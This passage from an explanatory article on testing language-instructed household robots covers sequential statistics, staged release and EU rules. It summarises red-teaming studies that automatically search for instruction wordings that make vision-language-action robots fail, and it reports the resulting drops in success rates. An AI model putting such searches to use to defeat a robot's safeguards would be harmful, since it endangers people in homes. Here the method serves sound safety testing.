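Yang, Liu and colleagues would accept a model only if it passes in every critical scenario, so that good results in easy scenarios can't make up for a failure in a critical one. In their illustration, two warehouse robots each complete 1,000 trials with people nearby. Robot A succeeds 94 per cent of the time but acts unsafely 12 times, while Robot B succeeds 91 per cent of the time and acts unsafely twice. The upper bounds on their rates of unsafe action are about 1.9 and 0.6 per cent, so with a limit of 1 per cent only Robot B passes, despite its lower success rate.

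### Stopping early without cheating

Stopping a 3,000-trial test early is harmless if the robot is clearly bad, for instance if it drops its first five cups. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as they look good makes a false positive more likely. A standard test's false-positive rate rises from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent if somebody checks it at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first favourable result.

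A sequential test allows for this. Suppose the company wants to show that the failure rate is below 2 per cent and hopes that it is really about 0.5 per cent. It keeps a running score that starts at 1:

$$E = \left(\frac{0.995}{0.98}\right)^{\text{successes}} \times \left(\frac{0.005}{0.02}\right)^{\text{failures}}$$

Each success raises the score $E$ by about 1.5 per cent, and each failure divides it by four. If the true failure rate is 2 per cent or worse, the chance that $E$ ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, however often the company checks it. The company can therefore stop and make its claim as soon as $E$ reaches 20. That takes 198 successes without a failure, and each failure adds about 91 more. A fixed test needs only 149 trials, but all of them must succeed. The calculation assumes independent trials, so it is simplest to take one request from each person.

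Sequential methods can also rank policies. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) does this with up to 50 per cent fewer real trials than existing rigorous methods. A world model can help predict which comparisons will be easiest. Wrong predictions lead to extra trials but don't weaken the guarantee, so this is a safer use of a world model than deciding whether a policy passes.

Scoring partial progress further reduces the number of trials needed. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a difference that takes 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish can take 18 with graded scores. But graded scores can hide a misunderstood instruction if they count progress on the wrong task. A robot that carries the wrong mug most of the way to the shelf should score zero.

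### Searching for instructions that fail

A random sample will probably miss rare but serious failures. If one request in 10,000 leads to an injury, a 3,000-trial test has only a 26 per cent chance of including such a request. At that rate, 10,000 robots that each take 20 requests a day would cause about 20 injuries daily. The company therefore has to search for dangerous cases, starting from a list of hazards, and build in limits on force and speed that apply however the robot interprets a request.

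A test can also search for wordings that cause failure. Karnik, Hong and colleagues automated this search in *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024). They gave a vision-language model a picture of the scene and a short description of a task the robot could do, and asked it for challenging instructions. The robot tried each instruction in simulation. They then used the ones it failed as examples in the next prompt and repeated the cycle.

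Later searches try to avoid finding the same failure over and over. Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, trained a generator to produce varied instructions. Srikanth, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models*, kept the best instruction in each of eight styles, such as slang or step-by-step directions. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, their score for an instruction is

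$$J = p(1-p)$$

This is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, which steers the search away from gibberish.

| Search | Robot model | Success before | Success on generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues, CALVIN benchmark | 3D-Diffuser | 90% | 53% |
| Karnik and colleagues, RLBench benchmark | 3D-Diffuser | 79% | 3% |
| Tong and colleagues, average | π0 and OpenVLA | 93.3% | 5.9% |
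| Srikanth and colleagues, LIBERO-Goal | OpenVLA-OFT | 97.4% | 63.9% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, LIBERO-Goal | π0.5 | 96.8% | 67.5% |

All the models in the table only choose actions, so they provide evidence about world models only by analogy. Karnik and colleagues also tried their CALVIN instructions on GR-1, which predicts future images as well as actions, and its success rate also fell sharply. They had refined the instructions against the other model, so the two models evidently share some weaknesses.

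Some of these instructions clearly aren't ordinary. One, from Srikanth and colleagues, asks the robot to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container". In their study, 40 people ranked the new instructions as more human-like than those from embodied red teaming or plain paraphrasing, but the participants' separate ratings showed no significant advantage over paraphrasing.

Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found failures on everyday phrases. In simulation, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6 per cent of the time with "turn on the stove". Writing "pepsi" instead of "Pepsi" raised one model's success rate by 44 percentage points. They tested 426 pairs of phrases on π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they estimate that about 21 would look significant by chance. But with 50 runs per phrase, chance can't explain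 the 94-point gap between the two stove instructions.

A search can find failures but can't measure how often people will encounter them. To estimate that, the company can count how often similar phrases appear in its recorded household requests. "Turn on the stove" will be common, while "aluminium beverage container" probably won't appear.

The company can then train on the failures. A real robot failed all ten attempts to follow one generated instruction for pushing a can, but succeeded in seven of ten after Srikanth and colleagues retrained the model. In simulation, retraining raised OpenVLA-OFT's success on held-out instructions from the same search from 63.9 to 88.9 per cent, while its success on the original instructions fell from 97.4 to 93.8 per cent. The company can't use an instruction it has trained on as evidence of how the model will handle new ones.

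Hostile users choose their words to defeat the robot's safeguards, so a failure rate measured in ordinary households is weak evidence of how often the robot would fail with them.

### Release in stages and test again

Even a good test only estimates what will happen in homes. The company might first send the robot to 100 households, with a person approving every plan, and expand only if the results stay within its limits. If each home makes ten requests a day, a month produces 30,000 requests. With a within-home correlation of 0.1, these provide about as much information as 970 independent trials, so even a month without failures would only put an upper bound of 0.3 per cent on the failure rate. Because requests from the same home are correlated, adding homes would lower that bound more than extending the trial.

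With the household's consent, the logs should link each request to the software version, prediction, movements and outcome. The company can't measure the failure rate from complaints alone, because many people will just move the cup themselves. It can also ask owners about a random sample of requests and check for requests repeated within a minute.

Yang, Liu and colleagues also recommend comparing current use with the conditions at release, because the old failure rate applies only to the old mix of requests.

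An update changes the robot rather than its owners, so the company should repeat the old scenes to find anything that has become worse, then test the new version on fresh requests with the sequential score reset to 1. If the update changes the language or prediction parts, the earlier trials no longer support the company's claim.

Field data from robot owners would be the best check on whether these models can be trusted with new instructions. RoboColosseum tested robots in homes, but hired operators ran the trials. Its pairwise comparisons show which model is better but not how often a model misunderstands people. Neither RoboColosseum nor the red-teaming studies recorded what owners ask of a robot they live with.

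### What the rules require

The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from January 2027 and sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". These machines must stay within their defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct them at any time, and their software-based safety systems must record data about safety-related decisions. The machines should also communicate their planned actions in a way operators can understand. An outside body must assess some safety components that use machine learning.

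It is less clear how far this applies to a household robot. A model that stops learning before sale may not count as self-evolving, and the Regulation leaves many domestic appliances to other EU product laws. ISO 13482, the 2014 international standard for personal care robots, requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from a robot's wrong autonomous decisions. Neither document sets a maximum rate for misunderstood instructions, so a robot could meet both and still regularly put the wrong mug on the shelf.

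### Open language and a finite test

People can give a robot endlessly many instructions, so no company can test them all. A sceptic might conclude that no finite test can justify trusting a robot that accepts open-ended instructions.

But the bound of $3/n$ limits how often requests from a stated population fail, and it doesn't depend on how many sentences are possible, just as a poll of a few thousand voters can describe a country of millions. It doesn't apply to any particular sentence, and it holds only while people keep asking for the same kinds of thing. The sceptic is right that we can't test a claim about anything anyone might ever say.

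A company can make a narrower claim, such as one about fetching and putting away 200 common objects. These requests vary less, and the robot will meet fewer new concepts and tasks. But it must still recognise and decline requests outside the tested range, such as "drain the pasta". Suppose 15 per cent of requests fall outside that range and the robot wrongly accepts one in ten of them. Those failures make up 1.5 per cent of all requests, which leaves only 0.5 per cent of the company's 2 per cent limit for failures in fetching and putting away the objects.
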